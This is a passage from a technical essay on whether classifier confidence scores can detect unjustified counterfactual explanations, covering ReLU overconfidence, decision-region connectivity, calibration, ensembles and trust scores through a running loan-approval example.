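with a matrix V and a vector a that belong to that piece. The theorem also covers leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them), convolutional and residual layers, and max or average pooling.

The proof follows an input x outwards as every feature is multiplied by a growing factor α. The point αx moves along a straight ray from the origin. Each piece is convex, so the ray can't leave a piece and come back to it later, and since there are only finitely many pieces, the ray must eventually stay in one of them forever. On that last piece, the logit for class k is

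f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

where v_k is the k-th row of V and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the features of x. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence in that class tends to 1.

For example, suppose no past customer of the bank earned more than £90,000, and that beyond this income the difference between the logits for "will repay" and "will default" is

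z = income / 50 − 1,

with income in thousands of pounds and no debt. With two classes, the softmax reduces to σ(z), the same sigmoid function that Platt scaling uses.

| Income | Logit difference z | Confidence in "will repay" |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 1 | 0.731 |
| £300,000 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| £550,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The bank has no data on anyone in this table, and the confidence is highest for the applicant least like its customers. Hein and colleagues point out that a classifier with the option to reject uncertain inputs will not detect such cases. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a network, doesn't help either. If the bank halves every logit, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at a higher income of £1,050,000.

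The theorem requires that no piece has two identical rows in V. If two classes had the same row on the last piece, the gap between their logits would stay constant. This happens, for instance, where every ReLU in some layer outputs zero and the logits no longer depend on the input. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it on all the outer pieces. The theorem also holds only for almost all directions. It excludes those where two classes tie for the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩, such as a ray that runs exactly parallel to the boundary between them.

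The third condition, that inputs can grow without limit, matters most for explanations. Pixel values don't meet it because they have a fixed range. Incomes have no strict upper limit, but a counterfactual search usually stays close to its starting point. The theorem gives no distance at which confidence becomes high, so it doesn't establish whether the classifier is confident in a patch £6,000 away.

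Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced the values back into it, confidence was still above 95% on over 98% of the images.

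Another of their tests more closely resembles a counterfactual search. On ordinary noise images, the digit network's confidence averaged 0.46, against 0.99 on real digits, and a random digit scored higher than a random noise image 99.8% of the time. By that measure, confidence detected unsupported points very well. The researchers then used an optimiser to raise the confidence on noise images by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average on noise rose to 1.000, and real digits scored higher than noise only 3.1% of the time, although the altered images still looked nothing like digits.

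So a score can work well on random points and fail on points that a search picked for their high scores. A search that maximises confidence picks points this way, and one that only requires confidence above a threshold does so to a lesser degree. The experiment did not check whether the altered noise images were justified, so it can't show that high-scoring *unjustified* regions are as easy to find.

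Many current networks use smoother functions than the ReLU, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the theorem does not automatically extend to them. One of these functions, the GELU, approaches a straight line for large positive inputs and levels off at zero for large negative ones. In the paper's measurement, however, the output of a network of GELUs kept growing in both directions.

#### Confident is not the same as disconnected

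Hein's theorem proves that a network can be confident at unsupported points. Those points may still be justified, so the theorem does not prove that unjustified regions can have high confidence.

Logistic regression is a ReLU network with no hidden layers and only one linear piece, so the theorem applies to it, and its confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction. Since logistic regression has no unjustified regions, the theorem can't imply that a network has them.

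The theorem helps once there is another reason to believe that an unjustified region exists. If such a region in a ReLU network contains the far end of a typical ray, confidence along that ray tends to 1, so the region's peak confidence M(U) is 1 and no threshold below 1 can remove the region. The theorem gives no such lower bound on the peak confidence in a bounded pocket like the £36,000 patch.

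### Other kinds of model

The table shows how confident each of several two-class classifiers is at points far from all training examples, and whether it can have unjustified regions.

| Classifier | Confidence far from the data | Unjustified regions possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Tends to 1 in almost every direction | No |
| Naive Bayes with bell curves | Tends to 1 when the curves differ in width | Yes |
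| Random forest | Constant in each outer cell, up to 1 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Always 1 | No |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2/3 or 1 | Yes |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | Tends to a constant set by the bias term | Yes |
| Gaussian process with a radial kernel | Returns to the prior, often 0.5 | Yes |

#### Models that stay confident

In logistic regression, the logit is proportional to the distance from the boundary, so confidence depends only on that distance. Logistic regression has no unjustified regions, so a confidence threshold can only reject justified points. According to *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), a ReLU network is essentially an affine classifier on the pieces that extend to infinity, so it behaves much like logistic regression far from its training data.

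Researchers disagree about how bad it is for a classifier to be confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues treat low confidence there as a minimal requirement for any classifier. *MACEst* (2021) also argues that confidence should fall with distance from the training data, because we know less about those regions. But someone who earns £550,000 probably can repay a modest loan, so a model that extends the trend from ordinary customers would probably be right about her. *Exactness at Inference* cites a proof that ReLU networks learn to extrapolate when the true relationship is linear and the training data are diverse enough. High confidence far from the data is a fault only when the trend stops holding, and the confidence score can't show whether it does.

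Naive Bayes provides an example in which the distant region is disconnected as well. Suppose there is one feature x, the two classes are equally common, and the classifier has fitted a bell curve to each. The blue curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the red curve has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The logit for red is

z = x²/2 − (x − 3)²/8 − ln 2,

which is positive for x above 1.42, where most red examples are, but also for x below −3.42. The red curve is wider, so very far to the left it is higher than the blue one even though both are tiny. If the red examples really follow their curve, a training set with 100 of them will have none below −3.42 about 94% of the time. The left-hand region is then unjustified. At x = −6 the logit is 7.18 and the confidence 0.999, and further left it tends to 1.

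Here, a confidence threshold meant to reject the unjustified region moves the explanation deeper into it. For a blue input at −3, the nearest red point is just beyond −3.42. If the explainer requires a confidence of 0.9, the closest point that qualifies is at −4.42, still in the unjustified region and one unit further from the data. The nearest justified point with that confidence is at 2.42, which is 5.42 away from the input, so the explainer doesn't choose it.

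A random forest's confidence stays constant far from the training data, because its outermost cells extend to infinity and each cell has a single score. Dey and colleagues generated artificial data inside a square from −1 to 1 and looked at the scores in a square twice as wide. Both the random forests and the ReLU networks were overconfident outside the data.

A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 is the most extreme case. Its confidence is always 1 because only one neighbour votes, and it has no unjustified regions. A confidence threshold therefore accepts every point, and is right to do so in terms of justification, even though a constant score carries no information about which points are justified.

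Moving from one neighbour to three (k = 3) is enough to create an unjustified region with maximum confidence. For example, three red training examples could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from the centre, with two blue examples close together just outside each corner, about 2.5 units from the centre. At the centre, the three nearest examples are all red, so the confidence in red is 1. At each corner, the three nearest examples are the red one there and the two blue ones beside it, so the classifier predicts blue. The red region in the middle therefore contains no correctly classified example.

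#### Models that fall back on a default

A support vector machine often measures similarity with the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The raw score of an input adds up its similarities to certain training examples, called support vectors, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, and then adds a constant b, the bias term. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, use this to show that far from all support vectors the sum vanishes and only b is left. The sign of b then decides the class. They prove that the area classified as positive is bounded if and only if b is negative.

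For example, suppose b is 0.4, red is the positive class, and Platt scaling converts scores to confidences with a factor of 1.5 and no offset. Far from the data, the classifier predicts red with confidence σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. If blue examples surround all the red ones, this outer red area may be disconnected from them and therefore unjustified, but a confidence threshold of 0.7 removes its distant part. In an example from Laugel and colleagues, a support vector machine trained on two measurements of iris flowers assigns a corner far from the training data to a class with no examples there. They attribute this only to the classifier's complexity, but the bias term may be the reason.

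"Far" depends on γ. The kernel drops to about 0.0001 at a distance of 3 when γ = 1, and at a distance of 0.3 when γ = 100. With a large γ, even a gap between two blue examples can therefore count as far away. If b is positive, the classifier labels that gap red, with a raw score near b. This could explain why Laugel found a larger share of unjustified area when he increased γ on the Boston Housing data. If so, many of these gaps should have modest confidence, and a confidence threshold should work better for this kind of model than for the three-tree forest. A gap could still score higher where the influence of several red examples overlaps.

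Hein and colleagues put a number on the fallback for a related model, the RBF network, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of such kernels with no bias term. With K classes, the confidence lies within ε of 1/K wherever the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, this gives r of about 2.16. Any unjustified region that lies entirely further out than that has a peak of at most 0.55, so a threshold of 0.6 is guaranteed to remove it. The guarantee does not cover pockets closer to the data, which are the ones a search for a nearby counterfactual is most likely to hit.

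Gaussian processes behave similarly for the same mathematical reason. A Gaussian process starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible score functions, and updates it with the training examples. A kernel determines how much each example influences the prediction at a given point. If the kernel is radial, this influence fades to nothing with distance and the prediction returns to the prior. With two classes and a prior that favours neither, the confidence returns to 0.5. Low confidence can therefore result from a lack of nearby data, but it also occurs at the boundary between two well-sampled classes, so confidence alone can't distinguish the two situations.

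We may not be able to work out from a formula how confident a newer model is where it has no training examples. TabPFN is a network for tables of data like the bank's. Its developers pretrain it on many artificial datasets so that it approximates Bayesian predictions for a new dataset. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that its uncertainty is closely tied to the prior that generated the artificial datasets. Unlike a Gaussian process, TabPFN may not become unsure far from the data, because it only approximates the Bayesian answer and the approximation could be poor for inputs unlike those in its artificial datasets. Its confidence in an empty pocket would therefore have to be measured.

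How confidence relates to justification therefore depends on the model family. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would remove the distant fallback area of the support vector machine above, leave the forest's empty cell untouched, and push the naive Bayes counterfactual further from the data. A post-hoc explainer that treats the classifier as a black box has no information about the model family, so it cannot predict which of these effects its threshold will have.

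## Do deep networks have disconnected decision regions?

The experiments that found unjustified regions used random forests and other classical models on tables with fewer than 70 features. Deep networks have many layers and often take images made of thousands of pixel values, so they may behave differently. If a network puts all inputs of a class into one connected region and classifies at least one training example of that class correctly, then every counterfactual in that class is justified, and a confidence filter would have no unjustified regions to detect. This can also be true of a class split into two regions, if each contains a correctly classified training example of that class.

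### Searching for paths between images

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths that stay inside a single class of CaffeNet, a network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Their search starts with two images in the same class and blends them equally to get a midpoint. If the network puts the midpoint in another class, the search moves it by the smallest change that brings it back. It then samples points along the two straight segments from the midpoint to the original images. If any of these points fall outside the class, it repeats the procedure on each segment, until every sampled point is in the class. The published algorithm has no rule for ending an unsuccessful search, so it would run forever if sampled points kept falling outside the class.

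The experiment used 1,000 image pairs of each of three kinds. In the first kind, both images were ordinary photographs from the validation set. In the second, one image was a photograph from another class, altered so that the network assigned it to the other image's class. In the third, one image was random noise, altered in the same way. The search found a path for all 3,000 pairs, usually close to a straight line. However, the regions are not convex. A random blend of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

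The pairs with an altered photograph matter most for explanations. A photograph changed slightly so that the network gives it a new class is essentially a counterfactual, so this experiment comes close to running Vulnerability Evaluation on a deep network. Every counterfactual passed, whereas the three explainers tested on forests had average pass rates between 62% and 91%, though on inputs chosen for their risk. With no failures in 1,000 tries, the failure rate for such pairs is probably below 0.3%.

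Other path experiments provide weaker evidence about unjustified regions. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) drew straight lines between all the test images of ships that a network classified correctly. It found that 89% of the lines stayed in the "ship" class, and that chains of those lines connected every pair of ships. But a search between correctly classified ships will rarely start inside an unjustified region. It can show that these ships share a region and still miss any number of other "ship" regions that contain none of them.

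The same limit applies to *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026). Swaminathan and Akgün joined four images from one class in a loop, using the path method of Fawzi and colleagues, and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed in the class. They did this 1,000 times for each of six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, and filled all 6,000 loops, although 61 needed substitute images or a rerun. Each loop consists of four paths, so the result also extends the finding about ordinary photographs from CaffeNet to newer networks.

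Filling loops with images of one class doesn't rule out pockets of another class, however. Suppose a small pocket classified as "cat" lies inside the "dog" region. In two dimensions, any surface that fills a loop around the pocket must include the pocket. In three or more dimensions, the surface can curve around it. These networks' inputs have 150,528 dimensions, so the surface has plenty of room to avoid the pocket.

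A connected region can also look disconnected on a low-dimensional slice, because patches that are separate on the slice may join outside it, just as a straight cut through a ring exposes two separate faces. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts the connected regions of a network's predictions, using a low-dimensional approximation to make the count feasible. A high count on a slice therefore doesn't contradict the path experiments.

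### When the width of a network forces a single region

Some networks cannot have disconnected regions, however anyone trains them. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved this for networks whose hidden layers are no wider than the input and never get wider from one to the next. With d input features and n_k units in hidden layer k, the condition is

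d ≥ n_1 ≥ n_2 ≥ … ≥ n_{L−1},

where layer L is the output. The activation function must also be continuous, strictly increasing and able to take every real value. The leaky ReLU qualifies, but the ordinary ReLU does not, because it is flat for negative inputs. Finally, the weight matrices of the hidden layers must have full rank, which here means that a layer's weighted sums can take any combination of values. Nguyen and colleagues consider this a weak requirement, because noise in the data and in training makes an exact loss of rank very unlikely.

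The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the values that lead to a given class satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is connected. Undoing the activation function bends this set, and undoing the weighted sums stretches it and may extend it into extra dimensions, but neither step disconnects it. Repeating both steps back to the input space shows that the decision region there is also connected.

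One extra unit is enough to break the guarantee. Take a single feature x and a leaky ReLU r(t) that returns t for positive t and t/2 for negative t. With one hidden unit, the score can only rise or only fall as x grows, so each class lies on one side of a threshold. With two hidden units, the network can compute

z = r(x) + r(−x) − 1/2 = |x|/2 − 1/2,

which is positive both for x above 1 and for x below −1. If all the training examples of this class lie above 1, the region below −1 is unjustified. At x = −9 the logit z is 4 and the confidence 0.98, and further out it tends to 1.

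These weights are hand-picked, but Nguyen and colleagues also found disconnected regions in networks they trained on a toy dataset with two features. Three hidden units were enough to produce them. In that dataset the examples of one class formed separate clusters, so the network was right to give that class separate regions.

*Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) describes the theorem as an explanation, for narrow networks, of what Fawzi and colleagues observed. The theorem doesn't cover CaffeNet, which uses ordinary ReLUs and has more units in its first layer than in its input. Swaminathan and Akgün also trained a smaller network on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100, and its first layer is wider than its input too, with 65,536 units (64 filters at each of 32 × 32 positions) for 3,072 inputs. The connected regions in these image classifiers must have some other cause.

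The theorem gives the bank little assurance either. With two features, any hidden layer of three or more units removes the guarantee, and practitioners usually use far more. Nguyen and colleagues also built a network of ordinary ReLUs with two features, two units per layer and a disconnected region, so keeping the layers narrow isn't enough with that activation function. The theory doesn't rule out unjustified regions in a typical network trained on loan data, and the path experiments on photographs don't show whether such a network has them.

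### Why a failed search proves little

Laugel and colleagues designed Local Risk Assessment for tables with few features and left high-dimensional data to later work. High-dimensional data is harder because random points lie farther apart as the number of features grows. If 10,000 points are scattered uniformly in a ball of radius 1, the distance from a typical point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.009 with two features, about 1 with the 58 features of the news dataset, and about 1.3 with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

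With 58 features, an ε large enough to bridge these gaps also allows a hop from the centre of the ball to its edge, across any strip of another class in between. The procedure may therefore miss unjustified pockets in the first ball and still lose real connections in the sparser outer layers. With a random forest, it found an unjustified region near 85% of the news articles, but these errors could make that figure too high or too low.

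Drawing more points is not a practical remedy, because halving the spacing between them with 58 features takes 2⁵⁸ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) times as many.

The search by Fawzi and colleagues works better on images because it places each new point where the path needs one. If it finds a path that stays in the class, the endpoints are connected, unless the path crosses a gap too narrow for the samples to hit. Failing to find a path does not prove that they are disconnected, because the search may have looked in the wrong places.

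Swaminathan and Akgün ran into this problem when they compared trained networks with untrained ones that had random weights. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the random ones. The other 643 reached the limit of the method's resolution, and they count these as unresolved because a filling might still exist. They also had to adjust the random networks, which otherwise put nearly every image in one class, so training may not account for the whole difference.

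They also checked for the opposite mistake, reporting a filled loop where there is a hole, by using an artificial region with a hole of known size. The method correctly failed to fill a loop around holes of radius 0.5 or more, where a radius of 1 means changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255. It missed holes of radius 0.25 or less. A strip of another class could likewise go undetected if it fell between the samples on a path.

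In the thesis, Laugel suspected that unjustified regions might be an even bigger problem in high dimensions. The image experiments suggest the opposite for deep networks, perhaps because an isolated region must be closed off in every direction and images have so many dimensions. His suspicion remains untested for forests on tables with many columns, because the sampling can't show whether it is correct.

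### Adversarial examples that pass both tests

If nearly everything in a class is connected, almost any point in it is justified, including points that the classifier gets wrong. Laugel's adversarial digits, for example, were all justified. He made them with the fast gradient sign method, which slightly brightens or darkens each pixel, whichever increases the network's error. Vulnerability Evaluation scales too poorly for images of this size, so he checked only straight lines.

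This test was demanding because a straight line can leave the class even where a curved path would stay inside it. The result is therefore good evidence of connection, and it agrees with what Fawzi and colleagues found for altered photographs. Laugel did not report the network's confidence on the adversarial images.

Nguyen and colleagues examined confidence in an experiment with rotated copies of a single handwritten 1. Copies within 5 degrees of the original formed the red class, and copies rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the blue class. The network had 784 hidden units, one per pixel, and leaky ReLUs, so by the theorem, the blue class must form one connected region even though its two groups of images are separate. Any path between the groups that stays in this region has to go around the red images.

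To find such a path, the researchers altered a red image slightly so that the network called it blue. They drew a straight line from a blue image in one group to the altered image, and another from the altered image to a blue image in the other group. The network predicted blue with high confidence at all 10,000 steps along each line, although the images in the middle of the path looked red. A second network, trained on all ten digits, had a similar path between two 5s that passed through an altered 4.

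Both networks classified all their training images correctly. If the ends of the path are training images, the altered 4 is justified and confidently classified as a 5, even though it is still a 4. An explainer that required both justification and high confidence would then accept it as a counterfactual.

The path also weakens the case for valuing justification. Justification is supposed to let a user extend her trust from a known example along a path, but this path passes through images she would label differently. A rule that kept paths in areas dense with training data might exclude this one.

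Nguyen and colleagues recommend wider networks, which can keep the two blue groups apart, but that width also makes unjustified regions possible. In a narrow network with leaky ReLUs, every point would pass the justification test as long as the network correctly classified one training example of the point's predicted class, so the test would be useless.

### Are counterfactuals adversarial examples by another name?

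Researchers disagree about whether anything formal separates the two. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search for either one as the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des) over x′,

where x is the original input, x′ the new one, y_des the desired output, d′ a distance between outputs, and λ sets how much reaching that output matters compared with staying close. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent. They also derive upper limits on how far apart the solutions can be, and check these limits on real datasets.

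*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by their purpose. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explanation is useless if the user can't see what changed. The paper adds that adversarial research rarely considers whether a change is plausible or achievable, and that explanations should alter few features, whereas most attacks, except those on a single pixel, alter many. Laugel also distinguishes the two by how perceptible the change is, but notes that this depends on the kind of data. The distinction works for photographs but is hard to apply to a loan application, where every altered number is visible.

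Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in meaning. On this view, "if your income were higher" is an explanation because income means something to the applicant, while a list of a thousand slightly brighter pixels is not. They conclude that good explanations of deep networks require a way to interpret what the hidden layers represent. This explains well why counterfactuals seem more natural for tabular data than for images, but a change described in meaningful terms can still exploit an error in the classifier.

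Freiesleben's own answer is more useful for judging a particular explanation. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be somewhat farther away. The same point can be both, as in his example of an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. If that were the smallest change that altered the decision, it would be a correct counterfactual for the classifier. It would also be an adversarial example, because having more pets does not make her more likely to repay.

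Telling the two apart by this criterion requires knowing the true class of the new input. For a digit, a person can look at the image. But a bank has no repayment record for an invented applicant, and it can't get one from a high score or a path to a past customer.

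## Do calibration and other uncertainty measures work better?

Every confidence score discussed so far came straight from the classifier. A developer who distrusts these scores can recalibrate them or replace them with another measure of uncertainty. Researchers designed most of these measures to detect wrong predictions or inputs unlike the training data. An unjustified point may be correctly classified and similar to the training data, so a measure that does well at those tasks may still miss it.

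### What calibration averages away

The usual grouped comparison of confidence with accuracy gives a single number, the expected calibration error, or ECE. For n predictions in groups B_1, B_2 and so on, Guo and colleagues define it as

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a group and conf is their average confidence. A single prediction contributes at most 1/n to this sum. A pocket that holds 0.01% of the applicants can therefore raise or lower the ECE by at most 0.0001, however wrong its confidence. The lowest ECE that Guo and colleagues achieved with temperature scaling, their preferred method, was 0.17%, which is still 17 times as large.

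They also describe a maximum calibration error for high-risk applications, which is the largest gap in any group instead of the average. This hardly helps, because each group collects predictions with similar scores, wherever they lie in the input space. If the pocket's group contains 10% of all applicants, the pocket makes up a thousandth of the group and shifts the group's gap by at most 0.001.

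Unjustified regions will often be this small. If we fix a region that holds 1% of the probability and then draw 1,000 training examples, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 23,000. A region without training examples therefore probably holds much less than 1%, although an unjustified region with misclassified examples could hold more. If no real applicant ever falls in the region, calibration doesn't constrain the scores there.

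One applicant in 10,000 might fall in the pocket by chance, but if the pocket lies close to hundreds of refused applicants, a counterfactual search could send all of them there. Guo and colleagues assume that training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution, but counterfactuals don't come from it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the distribution shifted.

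### Why temperature scaling can't improve the separation

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. The developer chooses T to fit the labels of held-out examples, and a T above 1 lowers every confidence. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, this cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. The largest logit stays the largest, so every input keeps its predicted class and all decision regions, including the unjustified ones, stay the same.

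With two classes, the scaled confidence is σ(|z| / T), where z is the difference between the logits and T is the temperature. It increases with |z| for every T, so scaling doesn't change how points rank by confidence. With T = 2, a threshold of 0.9 accepts the same points as a threshold of 0.988 before scaling. The chance that a random justified point has higher confidence than a random unjustified one is also unchanged.

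More flexible recalibration methods can reorder scores, but a method that computes the new score from the old one alone must give inputs with equal old scores equal new scores. In the three-tree forest, the empty cell and a point among the red training examples both have confidence 1, so no such method can distinguish them.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write the scaled probability of class k as

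π_k^β / Σ_j π_j^β, with β = 1/T,

where π_k is the original probability. For T = 2, this means taking square roots and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose input A has probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and input B has 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01. A starts with the higher confidence, but after scaling A has 0.586 and B has 0.613. The order changes because of how the leftover probability is divided between the losing classes. Whether this separates justified from unjustified points better or worse will depend on the classifier, since the formula contains nothing about the training data near A or B.

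Temperature scaling can also make a classifier overconfident when the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. A bank with few held-out customers could get this result by chance. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

### Disagreement between models

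An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, for example from different random starts. If a pocket arose by chance in one training run, the other models probably won't have it, so disagreement among the models could reveal it.

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the standard way to measure this. Let h_1(x), …, h_z(x) be the class probabilities from the z models, and let H be the entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Then

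- total uncertainty = H(average of the h_i(x)),
- aleatoric uncertainty = average of the H(h_i(x)),
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes, such as when similar customers sometimes repay and sometimes default. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model, and more data can reduce it.

Suppose the bank trains 20 networks, and only three have the patch around £37,000. Inside it, these three give "will repay" a probability of 0.9 and the other 17 give it 0.1. The average is 0.22, so the total uncertainty is 0.76 bits. Each network has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.29 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If all 20 networks had given 0.22, the total would have been the same but the epistemic part would have been zero. The ensemble can distinguish a place where the models disagree from one where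 they all predict mixed outcomes. If the bank uses one of the three networks with the patch, this disagreement is a useful warning that the network's own confidence of 0.9 doesn't give.

A random forest is an ensemble of trees, but if every leaf holds a single class, disagreement among the trees gives no information beyond the forest's confidence. Each tree then has an entropy of zero, so the epistemic uncertainty equals the entropy of the vote share, which is the forest's confidence in another form. In the three-tree forest, the epistemic uncertainty is zero in the empty cell, where all the trees vote red, and 0.92 bits at the stray training example A, where they split two to one. Training several whole forests could reveal the cell, since the cell depends on which examples each tree happened to draw.

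Disagreement between models also fails as a signal when they all make the same mistake. Naive Bayes has no randomness in its training, so copies trained on the same data are identical. Resampling the data would not help much in the example with two bell curves, because almost every resample would produce a red curve wider than the blue one. At x = −10, deep inside an unjustified region, nearly all the copies would predict red with high confidence. Sokol and colleagues similarly note that linear models can all be fairly certain about a point with no data around it, while more flexible quadratic models disagree there.

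### Approximate Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and averages its predictions over that distribution. The exact average is too hard to compute. *How Does Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Correlate with the Plausibility of Counterfactual Explanations* (Nikolov, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes several approximations. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction many times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and uses the mean and spread of the results. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights that is wider for weights the data determine less precisely.

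This averaging can limit the growth of confidence far from the data that affects ReLU networks. Suppose a network has two classes and we apply the Laplace approximation only to its last layer. The logit difference at an input then follows a bell curve with some mean μ and variance v, and the averaged confidence is approximately

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

In the earlier income example, the logit difference was income/50 − 1, with income in thousands of pounds. Suppose the slope of 0.02 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so that v = (0.01 × income)².

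| Income | Ordinary confidence | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 0.731 | 0.70 |
| £300,000 | 0.9933 | 0.91 |
| £550,000 | 0.99995 | 0.94 |
| Limit as income grows | 1 | 0.96 |

The mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to income, so their ratio approaches a constant. The averaged confidence therefore no longer approaches 1, but it still rises with distance from the data, and the applicant with £550,000 would pass a threshold of 0.9. The limit of the averaged confidence depends on how well the data determine the slope. A pocket surrounded by training examples is a harder case, because v may be small there, and the averaged confidence will then be close to the ordinary confidence.

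A developer can also change the training by generating artificial inputs away from the data and penalizing high confidence on them. This produces a new classifier, so it doesn't help someone who needs post-hoc explanations of the existing one. With two classes, a point with confidence near 0.5 is near a decision boundary, where small fluctuations in the score can flip the class. The penalty might therefore break an empty area into many unjustified regions, although a modest confidence threshold should remove them if their confidence stays low. The penalty also doesn't guarantee low confidence in areas that the artificial inputs miss.

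Nikolov compared ordinary networks with several uncertainty-aware ones on four datasets. For each kind of network, he trained ten instances, generated counterfactuals from each, and correlated the counterfactuals' average entropy with their average distance from real examples of the target class, a measure of implausibility. For the ordinary network with a standard search, the correlation was 0.98 on handwritten digits, 0.02 on California house prices and −0.75 on German Credit. On German Credit, the networks whose counterfactuals had lower entropy tended to produce *less* plausible ones. Each correlation is based on only ten instances, so those smaller than about 0.63 in size can't be distinguished from zero at the usual 5% level.

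His results for the ECE were inconclusive. On the digits, the ordinary networks with worse calibration gave more plausible counterfactuals (a correlation of −0.84), the reverse of what he expected. He also compared whole networks, so his results can't establish whether entropy identifies the bad counterfactuals within one network, as a user would need it to.

### Measures based on distance and density

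The measures so far depend on the models' outputs. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a trust score that uses the classifier only for its predicted class and otherwise relies on labelled examples. For each class, they first discard a fraction α of the examples in the sparsest areas, which may be outliers. The trust score of an input is then

distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

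A value below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one.

In the loan case, suppose the closest past customer who defaulted is at (33, 12), and the closest who repaid is at (49, 7). The counterfactual at (36, 10) is 3.6 from the first and 13.3 from the second, so its trust score is 3.6/13.3, or 0.27. The counterfactual at (45, 10) is 12.2 from the first and 5 from the second, so its score is 2.4. The trust score easily separates the unjustified counterfactual from the justified one here, whatever the classifier's confidence.

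It can also be tried on the three earlier examples of unjustified points with a confidence of about 1. For the forest, the table assumes the nearest blue example is at (2.5, 3.5). For naive Bayes, it assumes 100 examples of each class, with typical extreme values. Outliers are not filtered.

| Unjustified point | Confidence | Disagreement | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cell of the three-tree forest | 1 | 0 between trees | 0.60 |
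| Left-hand region of naive Bayes, at x = −6 | 0.999 | 0 between copies trained on the same data | 0.88 |
| Centre of the triangle, three nearest neighbours | 1 | 0 between copies trained on the same data | 1.25 |

The trust score detects the first two and misses the third. At the centre of the triangle, the closest training examples really are red, but the classifier gets all three of them wrong, so they can't justify a prediction. A simple fix would be to compute the distances using only correctly classified examples.

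The trust score also raises false alarms, because a justified counterfactual just across the decision boundary will often be closer to an example of the original class than to one of its new class. If a defaulter had been at (42, 10), the justified answer of £45,000 would have scored only 0.6. Requiring a score above 1 would therefore make counterfactuals somewhat less local, much as a high confidence threshold does.

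Jiang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that a classifier is likely to agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class, when the trust score is high, and likely to disagree when it is low. They add that this doesn't guarantee that the score detects errors, since even the optimal classifier is often wrong where outcomes are mixed. The theorem also doesn't cover paths or regions, and an isolated region is still unjustified even if the classifier makes the most reasonable guess there.

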